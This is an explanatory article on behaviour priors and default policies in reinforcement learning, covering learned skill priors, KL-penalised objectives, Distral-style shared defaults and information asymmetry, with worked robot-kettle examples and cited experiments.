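# Behaviour priors and default policies learned from offline data

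## What a behaviour prior is and where the idea came from

A behaviour prior is a learned estimate of what an agent is likely to do in a given situation. Researchers fit it to recorded behaviour, or to behaviour from earlier tasks, and use it to guide reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most of the work concerns robots and simulated bodies, for which trial and error takes a lot of resources.

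Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is gripping the handle of a kettle, and that in recordings of people steering the arm by remote control, a lift usually follows this grasp and a sweep across the counter almost never does. A model fitted to those recordings gives lifting a high probability in this state and sweeping a low one, before the arm has received any reward for its new task. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, used the kettle example to motivate SPiRL, their method for learning such a prior. Lifting may still be the wrong choice, because the prior reflects what usually came next in the recordings and the new task may reward something else.

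### The basic vocabulary

The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the kettle. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, often a small motor command. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s).

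The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning at several timescales, give the standard form:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37.

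*Offline data* is recorded behaviour collected before the current learning begins. For the arm it might be a long list of states, each paired with the action the human operator took, often with no reward labels. The simplest use of such data is *behavioural cloning*, which means training a policy by supervised learning to copy the recorded actions. Where states and actions are few enough to count, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, write the cloned policy as a fraction:

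π(a | s) = T(s, a) / T(s)

T(s) is the number of times state s appears in the recordings, and T(s, a) is the number of those times the operator took action a. If the operator grasped the kettle 20 times, then lifted it 18 times and tilted it twice, the cloned policy in that state lifts with probability 0.9, tilts with probability 0.1 and never sweeps. In a state that never appears in the recordings, the cloned policy picks an action uniformly at random.

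That "never" can be due to chance. An operator who sweeps once in thirty grasps has about an even chance of not sweeping in 20 recordings. If that happens, the cloned policy has no sweeping in its *support*, the set of actions to which it gives more than negligible probability, and an agent that explores by sampling from the policy will not discover what sweeping does. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that in some tasks, when the recordings are too few, at least half of all possible datasets yield a cloned policy whose support contains no policy that performs nearly as well as the operator. This matters in practice because, as they note, cloning followed by reinforcement learning is now standard in fields from robotics to language. *TMRL* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies, identifies the same narrowness in cloned policies as an obstacle to later exploration.

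### Skills and the vectors that stand for them

A *skill* is a short sequence of actions, such as lifting a kettle, that an agent can choose as one unit. Skills are better units for planning a kitchen task than single motor commands. Recordings rarely come with skill labels, so the learning method has to find the skills itself.

Many methods do this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a stretch of recorded actions into a short vector, and the decoder learns to rebuild the actions from that vector. Because the vector is short, the rebuilt actions can match the recording only if the vector preserves what separates one kind of movement from another. In the variational autoencoder, the usual version, training also pulls the vectors towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a vector drawn at random from that distribution should decode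 into a plausible movement. The vector, written z, is called a *latent variable* because it does not appear in the recordings.

A new agent can then act on two levels. Its *high-level policy* chooses a vector z based on the current state, and the decoder turns z into individual actions. When the skill ends, the high-level policy chooses again. A *skill prior* is a learned distribution over z given the current state. When the arm has its gripper on the kettle, the prior puts most of its probability on vectors that decode into lifting.

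### Measuring a departure from the prior

To use a prior as a reference, a learning method needs a number for how far the agent's policy has moved away from it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each action, with the policy's own probabilities as weights:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π0(a)]

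The symbol π0 stands for the reference. Let π0 give lifting a probability of 0.9 and sweeping 0.1, and let the agent's policy give each of them 0.5. The divergence is then

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

An agent that copies the reference exactly scores zero. One that reverses it, sweeping nine times in ten, scores 1.76.

The measure is not symmetric, so it matters which distribution is the reference. Exchanging the two in the worked example gives 0.37. If π0 gives sweeping a probability of zero, any sweeping makes the divergence infinite, which is a reason to be wary of a reference estimated by counting actions in a few recordings. Several of the methods described below subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalise the agent for departing from the reference.

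### Why sparse reward makes learning slow

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, for example when the arm earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 before that. Until the agent first succeeds, every attempt earns 0, so the rewards don't show it how to improve. If success takes ten particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts.

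Skills can shorten the search, because ten skills of ten actions each cover a hundred time steps with ten decisions, but they can also lengthen it. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small simulated grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with a reward of 1 at a goal in the last room and 0 elsewhere. They gave one agent four ready-made skills, each of which followed the best route to one of the doorways. This agent also kept all its single-step moves, yet it learned more slowly than an agent with no skills.

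The cause was the random search at the start. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and whenever the agent randomly picked a skill, the skill took it back to a doorway and undid its progress. When Jong and colleagues switched off the four skills in the goal room only, the agent learned faster than one without skills. Withholding the skills for the first 20 attempts also helped, but only after those attempts.

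Pertsch and colleagues add that having too many skills makes learning harder. A rich set of recordings contains many behaviours, and an autoencoder encodes all of them in the space of z. The high-level policy must then search among all of them, though most are useless in any one state. In their block-stacking and kitchen simulations, an agent that chose among learned skills without a prior did about as well as an agent that learned from scratch, or worse. The four-room experiment is weaker evidence for this point than it may seem, because it had only four skills. Its agent had a different problem, which was using skills in the wrong place. A skill prior could ease both problems, because it lowers the probability of skills that rarely follow the current state in the recordings.

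Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed theoretically when skills help in environments with sparse reward and no randomness. They found that skills help less when solutions share few recurring patterns and so are hard to compress. Their results also suggest that skills help with exploration more than with learning from existing experience, and that inflexible skills can worsen performance.

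### From macro-actions to behaviour priors

The idea of reusable stretches of behaviour is much older than deep learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, trace it to AI planning research of the early 1970s. Its simplest form is the macro-action, a fixed sequence that runs from start to finish whatever happens on the way. They replaced the macro-action with the *option*, which has its own policy, a stopping condition and a set of states in which it may start. In their example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops when the door is open, and can start only where there is a door. A skill prior goes further by using the current state to estimate how likely each skill is, rather than only whether it is allowed.

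The practice of learning a reference policy and keeping the agent close to it developed at DeepMind. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) wanted to train one system on several tasks at once. Sharing a single network across tasks often made learning worse, because training on one task could disrupt what the network had learned for another. They instead gave each task its own policy and added a shared one. The shared policy is trained to imitate the task policies and ends up close to their average, while each task policy is trained with a KL penalty for diverging from the shared policy. What is learned on one task can then transfer to the others through the shared policy.

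Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, called the reference policy a *default policy* and hid part of the agent's information from it, so that it would learn behaviour that makes sense without that information. For example, a simulated humanoid has to walk wherever its goal is, so a default policy that is not given the goal can still learn to walk. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used the broader term "behavior priors" for any such knowledge about likely solutions, whether a person writes it by hand or a system learns it from data.

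In *Distral* and in the 2019 experiments, the reference came from agents that were learning from reward. In late 2020, three methods, SPiRL, OPAL and PARROT, used offline data instead. This made much more data available, since recordings can be useful without task or reward labels, but it also made the prior depend on what the recordings contained.

Offline skill discovery is now an established part of the field. Klissarov and colleagues treat it as one of three main routes to reusable behaviour, alongside learning from the agent's own experience and using large pretrained models. They divide offline methods into those that infer a latent z for each stretch of behaviour, such as SPiRL and OPAL, and those that select later states in a recording as subgoals. They also list several unsolved problems. Training can converge on useless ways of dividing the recordings, many methods ignore reward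 labels even when the data has them, and most tests use simulated robot navigation with little randomness. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) identifies a more basic limit: a learner confined to recordings cannot correct its mistakes by trying again.

An autoencoder that learns skills by rebuilding actions groups movements by their motor commands. In *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) instead train the decoder to predict where the agent will end up, given the skill and the current state. Two different sequences of commands with the same outcome can then count as one skill. The resulting skills outperformed those learned by rebuilding actions on most of their navigation and manipulation benchmarks.

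### Two readings of a learned default

A prior can guide an agent's exploration and constrain the solution it ends up with, and Tirumala and colleagues allow for both. Suppose the arm's new task gives slightly more reward for sliding the kettle than for lifting it. If the prior only guides the early search, an arm with enough training will slide the kettle, and its final behaviour won't show that it started with a habit of lifting. If the prior's influence lasts, the arm may keep lifting and receive slightly less reward.

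A learned default may have a lasting influence on choice, or it may only determine where the learner looks first. A lasting influence would resemble the role that shard theory gives to shards. Shard theory is a proposal from AI alignment research about how training forms values in people and artificial agents. Its basic unit is the *shard*, which the online forum LessWrong describes as a computation that steers behaviour in particular contexts and that reinforcement has strengthened.

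## How a penalty for leaving the default changes what an agent does

A default policy π0 influences learning through a penalty, and the size of that penalty decides how much reward it takes to change the agent's behaviour. For a single decision in state s, training aims for the policy π with the highest score:

score(π) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π ‖ π0)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If the decision has no later consequences, this value is the reward. The penalty weight α sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the default. At α = 1, one unit of divergence cancels out one unit of reward. Some methods fix α by hand, while SPiRL adjusts it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

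When the robot arm has its gripper on the kettle, the default lifts with probability 0.9 and sweeps with probability 0.1. In this example, the new task gives a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for lifting. At α = 1, five possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Chance of sweeping | Expected reward | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lift | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Copy the default | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
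| Best possible | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Always sweep | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

Sweeping is the only action that earns anything, yet the best policy under this penalty still lifts about three times in four.

### The best policy for one decision

The best policy has an exact formula:

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the arm, sweeping gets a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27 and lifting gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the probability of sweeping is 0.27/1.17 = 0.23.

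Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the best policy no such trade helps, so a small increase in any action's probability must change the score at the same rate, λ:

Q(s, a) − α ln[π(a | s)/π0(a | s)] − α = λ

Solving for π(a | s) gives π(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the same for every action.

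There is also a route without calculus. If π* stands for the policy in the formula, then the score of any other policy is

score(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of π from π*. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the single best policy. The even split in the table scores 0.17 below π*, which is exactly its divergence from π*.

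The formula is older than the behaviour priors described here. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a framework for training language models to reason, builds on the same formula.

### What Q means over many steps

Most actions affect what happens later. Over a whole sequence of decisions, the agent maximises the expected value of

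Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π0(· | sₜ))]

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this objective and the same formula for its best policy. Only the meaning of Q changes. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the result by working backwards from the last decision, treating each step as a one-step problem with Q in place of the reward. Q(s, a) is now the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is

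V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π ‖ π0) = α ln Z(s)

Q is therefore the total expected reward after the agent takes the action, minus the expected penalties on its later choices. It excludes the penalty on the present choice, which the formula already accounts for through π0.

The penalty makes an action less attractive if it leads to states where the agent must keep departing from its default. Suppose sweeping earns its reward of 1 only if the arm then makes three correct moves, each with probability 0.5 under the default, so the default would make all three one time in eight. With no discounting and no randomness in the environment, the value of sweeping at α = 1 is ln(e/8 + 7/8) = 0.19, and the probability that the arm sweeps falls from 0.23 to 0.12. An agent without a penalty would value sweeping at 1, since it could make the correct moves every time.

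A default can also match the task most of the time, so that the penalty is small. Tirumala and colleagues plotted the divergence from the default for a simulated humanoid that walked to one target after another. The default received information only about the humanoid's own body. The divergence stayed low while the humanoid walked and rose sharply each time a new target appeared and it had to turn.

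### When a rarer action overtakes a commoner one

Taking logarithms of the formula turns the product into a sum:

ln π(a | s) = ln π0(a | s) + Q(s, a)/α − ln Z(s)

The default and the reward add up in log-probability. Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out when we compare two of them. The rarer action becomes the more probable one only when its advantage in Q satisfies

Q(rare) − Q(common) > α ln(p_common / p_rare)

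where both probabilities come from the default. For the kettle the threshold is α ln 9, or 2.20 at α = 1 and 0.55 at α = 0.25. An advantage of 1 is too small in the first case and sufficient in the second.

The table below gives sweeping the same advantage of 1 in three states that differ only in the default.

| State | Sweeping under the default | Advantage needed at α = 1 | Sweeping at α = 1 | Sweeping at α = 0.25 |
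|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper above a bare counter | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Gripper on the kettle | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Gripper on a full kettle | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

At α = 1 the arm usually sweeps when it is above the bare counter and usually lifts when it holds the kettle, even though the task reward for sweeping is the same in both states. The agent's behaviour switches abruptly at the threshold if it always takes its most probable action, but changes gradually if it samples from its policy.

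The reward advantage needed to leave the default grows only with the logarithm of the default's preference for the common action. If that preference becomes ten times stronger, the required advantage rises by 2.3α, so a moderate reward can overcome even a very strong default when α is small. By contrast, a linear gap in reward becomes an exponential gap in probability, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. At α = 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by about 22,000.

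### Equal rewards, weak penalties and missing actions

If every action in a state has the same Q, the reward factor cancels and the best policy is exactly the default, for any α above zero.

A large α has nearly the same effect even when rewards differ. At α = 10, the arm on the kettle sweeps with probability 0.11, barely more than under the default. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that a learner can do very well on such a heavily penalised objective but poorly on reward alone.

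As α approaches zero, the agent puts all its probability on the actions with the highest Q. If several actions tie, the default still determines how that probability is divided among them. Suppose sweeping and sliding both have a Q of 1, lifting has a Q of 0, and the default gives sweeping nine times the probability of sliding. Lowering α makes the probability of lifting approach zero, but the best policy still sweeps nine times as often as it slides. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct this by adding reward to good outputs that are rare under the default. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased the variety of outputs without lowering their quality.

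Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested ties in a small experiment with 100 actions in four blocks, rewarding two of the blocks equally. With any penalty weight above zero, a policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, kept using both rewarded blocks. The formula predicts this when the default covers both.

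An action with probability zero under the default keeps probability zero however large its finite reward, because the agent's probability for an action is a product that includes the default's. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that, in the limit of small α, the agent maximizes reward without the penalty, but only over the actions that the default allows. Tirumala and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent never samples a whole course of behaviour outside the default's support.

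Neural networks that choose among a fixed set of actions usually give every action a nonzero probability. But an action with a default probability of one in a million needs an advantage of about 13.8α to become more likely than a near-certain one. The agent also has to discover that advantage, and if it explores by sampling from the default, it will try the action about once in a million attempts. The formula uses a known Q, so it leaves out this difficulty.

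In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for language models. They gave models before and after reinforcement learning at least 1,024 attempts at each of about 3,400 questions with checkable answers. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the original had solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. Training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the originals could already find. The training procedure reset the reference from time to time, so this is not a clean test of a fixed default.

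A default can also be too narrow even when it gives every action a nonzero probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that training became unstable as the default's spread shrank.

### The entropy bonus as a default without preferences

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions. It turns out to be the same penalty with a uniform default. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity behind this:

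−KL(π ‖ π0) = H(π) + Σ π(a) ln π0(a)

H(π) is the entropy. If π0 gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n, the last term is −ln n whatever the agent does. Penalising divergence from this uniform default then differs from rewarding entropy only by a constant, so both have the same best policy. A uniform default encourages variety in every state but contains no information about kettles.

With any other default, the last term acts like an extra reward of α ln π0(a | s) for each action. At α = 1 this is −0.11 for lifting the kettle and −2.30 for sweeping, and the difference is the threshold of 2.20. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) notes that one can always absorb a non-uniform prior over actions into the reward. An observer who sees only a trained agent's choices therefore cannot tell whether it has a default that favours lifting or an extra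 reward for lifting in that state. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when something changes, such as when α falls but the extra reward stays the same.

Even a uniform default can make agents more alike. Two training runs of the same algorithm often produce agents that earn similar rewards but behave differently. Hussing and colleagues proved that if the two runs' estimates of Q in a state differ by at most Δ, then setting α to Δ/κ or higher keeps the KL divergence between their policies below 2κ. The bound holds because the shared default cancels in the log form, leaving only the difference in Q divided by α. Their algorithm raises α where its own two estimates of Q disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 with little loss of performance, although learning took somewhat more experience.

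### The default as a Bayesian prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence to get a posterior probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it this way for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The default is the prior, exp(Q/α) is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior.

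To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is "optimal" and set the probability of "yes" to exp(reward), with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. In the kettle example at α = 1, sweeping then has a reward of 0 and a likelihood of 1, while lifting has a reward of −1 and a likelihood of 0.37. Bayes' rule gives sweeping a posterior probability of

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.37) = 0.23

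which is the earlier answer.

This reading gives a reason for the penalty, which might otherwise look arbitrary. An agent that maximises reward alone should put all its probability on the best output, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal for a language model, whose outputs should stay varied and fluent. With the penalty, the agent aims for a full distribution over outputs instead. They also separate choosing the target distribution from approximating it. A poor result can come from a reward that misdescribes the task or from training that never reaches π*, and these problems need different remedies. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing α.

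The analogy is limited because the "evidence" is a reward that someone chose, and the posterior does not describe what the agent believes about the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore classes the approach as "computation, not statistical inference". O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show why this matters with a choice among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1, most give slightly less than 1, and one gives either +2 or −2, with equal chances and the same result every time. An agent with many attempts ahead should try the unknown action once, because it will then know which action is best. But the unknown action's expected reward is 0, so the formula gives it less weight than the others. With 100 actions, a uniform default and α = 1, the agent picks it about once in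 270 attempts.

Levine shows that exact Bayesian inference makes the agent seek risk when the environment is random, because it counts lucky outcomes as part of the evidence for an action. An action with a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise no reward has an expected reward of 0.1, but exact inference values it at ln(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), about 5.4. The penalised objective avoids this by letting the agent adjust only its policy, not the odds in the environment. The Bayesian reading is therefore exact for single decisions with known rewards and for environments without randomness, and approximate elsewhere.

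### Fixed defaults and moving ones

All the results so far assume that π0 stays fixed. Many algorithms instead penalise the agent for departing from its own recent policy. Each round of training uses the same formula, but the long-run effect is very different.

Suppose the training procedure replaces π0 with the agent's latest policy after every round, and Q stays the same. Each round adds Q/α to the log-probabilities, so after k rounds the policy is the one that a fixed default would give with a penalty weight of α/k. At α = 1, the arm on the kettle sweeps with probability 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two, 0.69 after three and 0.94 after five. With a fixed default, the probability would stay at 0.23 however long training continued. A moving default still limits how much the policy changes in each round, but the original preference for lifting fades. After many rounds, the original default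 affects the policy in only two ways: actions it gave zero probability stay at zero, and actions tied for the highest Q keep their original relative probabilities.

Small policy updates help when estimates of Q are noisy, because the policy then reflects the average of many past estimates, as *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) describes. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) uses a moving default to train language-model agents on tasks that last several minutes. The model has already changed by the time a task ends, so Zhang penalizes it for departing from the older version that produced the data and needs no separate reference model.

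Training a language model on human preferences usually combines two restrictions, according to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026). A penalty for moving away from the initial model discourages outputs that exploit flaws in the learned reward, and a limit on each update keeps training stable. As the current model moves away from the initial one, the two restrictions together leave less room for improvement. He, Qu and colleagues replaced them with a weighted sum of two KL penalties, one towards the initial model and one towards the current model. In a test of helpfulness, a judge model preferred the resulting answers to the initial model's in 88% of comparisons, against 81% for the standard method.

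Their formula also shows that the penalty for leaving the initial model has the lasting effect. If that penalty makes up a share w of the total penalty α and Q stays fixed, repeated rounds converge to the policy that a fixed default with weight wα would give. The penalty for leaving the current model affects only how quickly the agent gets there.

A default that learns alongside the agent could unintentionally become a moving default. Tirumala and colleagues point out that if the default, π0, received all the information the policy has, the best π0 would be a copy of the policy, and the penalty would vanish. For the penalty to keep favouring some behaviours over others, such a default must lack some of the agent's information or capacity.

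## How hidden information shapes the default

Distral and the methods that followed it train the default to match the agent's behaviour while the agent is still learning. These methods withhold information from the default, usually the agent's goal or task, to keep it from becoming a copy of the agent's policy. The choice of what to withhold affects which behaviours the default learns.

### Why a fully informed default becomes a copy

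Teh and colleagues show the problem in the single-task case, where the default has only one policy to match. Training makes the default and that policy equal, so the agent ends up maximising reward alone, like an agent with a moving default.

A default shared among several tasks cannot copy all their policies if those policies differ, but early in training they may not differ enough. Suppose an agent solves the easiest of eight mazes before finding any reward in the other seven. The default comes to match the successful policy, and the penalty pulls the other seven policies towards it. All eight can then settle on one behaviour that explores too little to find the remaining rewards. Distral adds an entropy bonus to prevent this. In an experiment with eight mazes, the versions without the bonus learned faster but finished with lower scores.

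Galashov and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which they called *information asymmetry*. They divide the policy's inputs into a part that the default also receives, x_D, and a hidden part, x_G. For a walking robot, x_D might be the angles and speeds of its joints and x_G the location of its target. The agent then maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL(π(· | x_D, x_G) ‖ π0(· | x_D))]

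Wherever the agent's choice of action depends on x_G, the default cannot copy it.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that reappeared somewhere else each time. One agent was penalized for departing from an older copy of its own policy, refreshed every 100 steps. Another was penalized for departing from a default policy that received only information about the robot's body. Both did better than an agent with neither penalty, and the agent with the restricted default did best. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from keeping the policy from changing too fast, and the rest from withholding information from the default.

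### The best default is a weighted mixture

Let w stand for the task, π_w for the agent's policy on that task, and x for everything the default receives, which may include past states and actions. Training chooses the default that minimises

Σ_w p(w | x) KL(π_w(· | x) ‖ π0(· | x))

where p(w | x) is the probability that the agent is doing task w, given x. Only the terms with ln π0 depend on the default, so the same π0 also maximises

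Σ_w p(w | x) Σ_a π_w(a | x) ln π0(a | x)

This is the standard objective for fitting a distribution to data, and here the data are the agent's actions. The best fit gives each action the frequency with which the agent takes it in situation x:

π0(a | x) = Σ_w p(w | x) π_w(a | x)

The best default is thus a mixture of the task policies, with each policy weighted by how likely its task is given the history (Tirumala et al.).

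Suppose the robot arm's policy lifts with probability 0.9 when the task is to fill the kettle and 0.1 when the task is to clear the counter. If the two tasks are equally likely, the best default lifts with probability 0.5. If the arm has just turned on the tap, filling is more likely. If the probability of filling is now 0.8, the best default lifts with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

These weights keep the default's behaviour coherent over time. Sampling from it produces the same behaviour as picking a task at random and following that task's policy to the end. With fixed, equal weights, the default would in effect pick a new task at every step.

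The default policy gives some probability to every action that the policy for any likely task would take. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes Distral's default as "more or less the union of the task policies".

Even the best default leaves some penalty. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), which presents a system called SCAMPER for controlling a simulated rat, splits the average divergence into two parts:

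average KL(π ‖ π0) = I(hidden information; action) + KL(mixture ‖ π0)

The term I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the hidden information helps to predict the agent's action once x is known. The last term is zero when the default equals the mixture. For the kettle with equally likely tasks, the mutual information is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the policy were the same for both tasks in some state, the mutual information and the agent's penalty would both be zero there.

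The penalty therefore discourages the agent from letting the goal influence its actions. Galashov and colleagues relate it to the *information bottleneck*, a limit on how much information can pass from one part of a system to another. They point out that a default learned in this way encourages the agent to act alike in all situations where the default receives the same information, without favouring any particular behaviour in advance.

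### Training the policy and the default together

The training loop in Galashov and colleagues has four steps:

1. The agent acts for a few steps with its current policy and records the states, actions and rewards.
2. A value network learns to predict Q, the reward to come minus α times the later divergences from the default.
3. The policy changes so as to increase Q − α KL(π ‖ π0), while the default stays fixed.
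4. The default changes so as to reduce KL(π ‖ π0), while the policy stays fixed.

The loop then starts again. In step 4, the default learns to reproduce what the policy does through supervised training, a process known as *distillation*. The default never receives a reward of its own.

Distral follows the same pattern, with a separate policy for each task. In some versions, each task policy adds its own correction to the shared network's output, so every task can immediately use whatever the default learns. Tirumala and colleagues store the agent's experience and reuse it many times. They also compute the penalty from a slightly older copy of the default, which makes training more stable.

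In all three methods, the default comes from policies trained with reward and forms while they are still learning, unlike priors fitted to recordings. This difference matters for whether such defaults count as products of reinforcement. Because the default comes from these policies, it can help only after the agent has found something worth repeating. It helps by carrying what works for one goal over to others.

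Teh and colleagues illustrated this in a small grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task put the goal in a different place, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default received the agent's position, previous action and previous reward, but not the goal. In the corridor it learned to keep moving in the same direction. An agent that has just moved left is probably heading for the left-hand room, so the mixture formula gives most of the weight to policies that continue left. Agents trained with this default learned faster than agents that learned each task separately.

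The results were less clear when the tasks had less in common. In three-dimensional mazes and navigation tasks, Distral learned faster and scored higher than the alternatives. Eight levels of a laser-tag game differed much more in their maps and required behaviour, and on these Distral was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each level.

### What the default learns from different inputs

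Tirumala and colleagues tested the effect of the default's inputs with a simulated ant with four legs and eight motors. In a small arena, the ant had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It received a reward of 10 for each part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. The starting positions changed at random with every attempt. Agents easily got stuck after learning the easier part, walking to their own target, and never discovered the reward for moving the box.

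The policy always received the state of the ant's body, the positions of the box and the targets, and which target was which. To find out what the restricted defaults had learned, the researchers let each one control the ant by itself. A default that received only the state of the body had learned to walk and wandered around the arena. One that also received the box's position went to the box and pushed it. One that received the targets' positions but not the box's headed for the targets.

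The agent trained with the body-and-box default learned fastest, probably because pushing the box at random sometimes moves it onto its target, so the agent discovers a reward it would otherwise miss. Undirected walking also helped because it kept the agent exploring with a working gait.

This ranking depends on the task. Tirumala and colleagues note that the default that headed for the targets might work better if touching the box reduced the reward. Defaults given only body information tended to do best on tasks that involved only walking. A designer who chooses what to hide is therefore supplying knowledge about the task, such as a guess that the box matters when the default is given its position.

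Galashov and colleagues hid all inputs from one default, so it could learn only how often the agent took each action overall. They trained the agent on 30 first-person tasks, including navigation and laser tag, with 648 possible actions at each step. The default moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with a uniform default. The learned default brought no gain with a smaller set of actions that people had already designed to favour forward movement.

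In their experiments with simulated bodies, the learned default greatly sped up learning when reward was sparse and the body was complex, but had little or no effect when reward was frequent or the body was simple. They suggest that frequent reward already gives a strong learning signal, and that a simple body may have few movement patterns worth storing.

The divergence also shows when the hidden information matters. In the humanoid task of Tirumala and colleagues, it spiked at each new target and subsided once the humanoid had settled into walking in the new direction. While the humanoid walks straight, the position of its limbs largely determines its next movement, so the default predicts the policy well. At a new target, the right movement depends on the target's location, which the default does not receive. When the default controlled the humanoid by itself, the humanoid mostly walked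 forward and occasionally turned sharply, because the default had learned that the agent sometimes turns but had no information about when. Galashov and colleagues found similar spikes when their four-legged robot neared a target and had to stop and turn.

### What memory adds

A default can also have less capacity than the policy. Tirumala and colleagues studied this with a task in which a point moved among four targets, numbered 0 to 3, and earned a reward of 10 for each correct visit. The next target depended on the previous two. After visits to target 1 and then target 0, for example, the next target was 2 with probability 0.9. After visits to target 2 and then target 0, it was usually 3. The researchers chose these probabilities so that, given only the latest target, the other three were equally likely to be next.

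The policy received the identity of the next target, while the defaults received only the positions of all four targets. A default with memory, built on an LSTM network, reproduced the order of the targets closely. One without memory learned to travel from target to target but chose among them roughly at random. Memory improves the default's estimate of p(w | x) in the mixture because the history contains evidence about the hidden target.

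The default with memory did better on a new task, in which the agent earned a bonus of 50 for visiting the four targets in one particular order. The transition probabilities made this order more likely than a random one. Before any further training, the default with memory earned an average of 82, and the one without memory earned 34. Agents that started from the default with memory also learned the task faster. But such a default would presumably do worse if the new order had rarely occurred in the original task.

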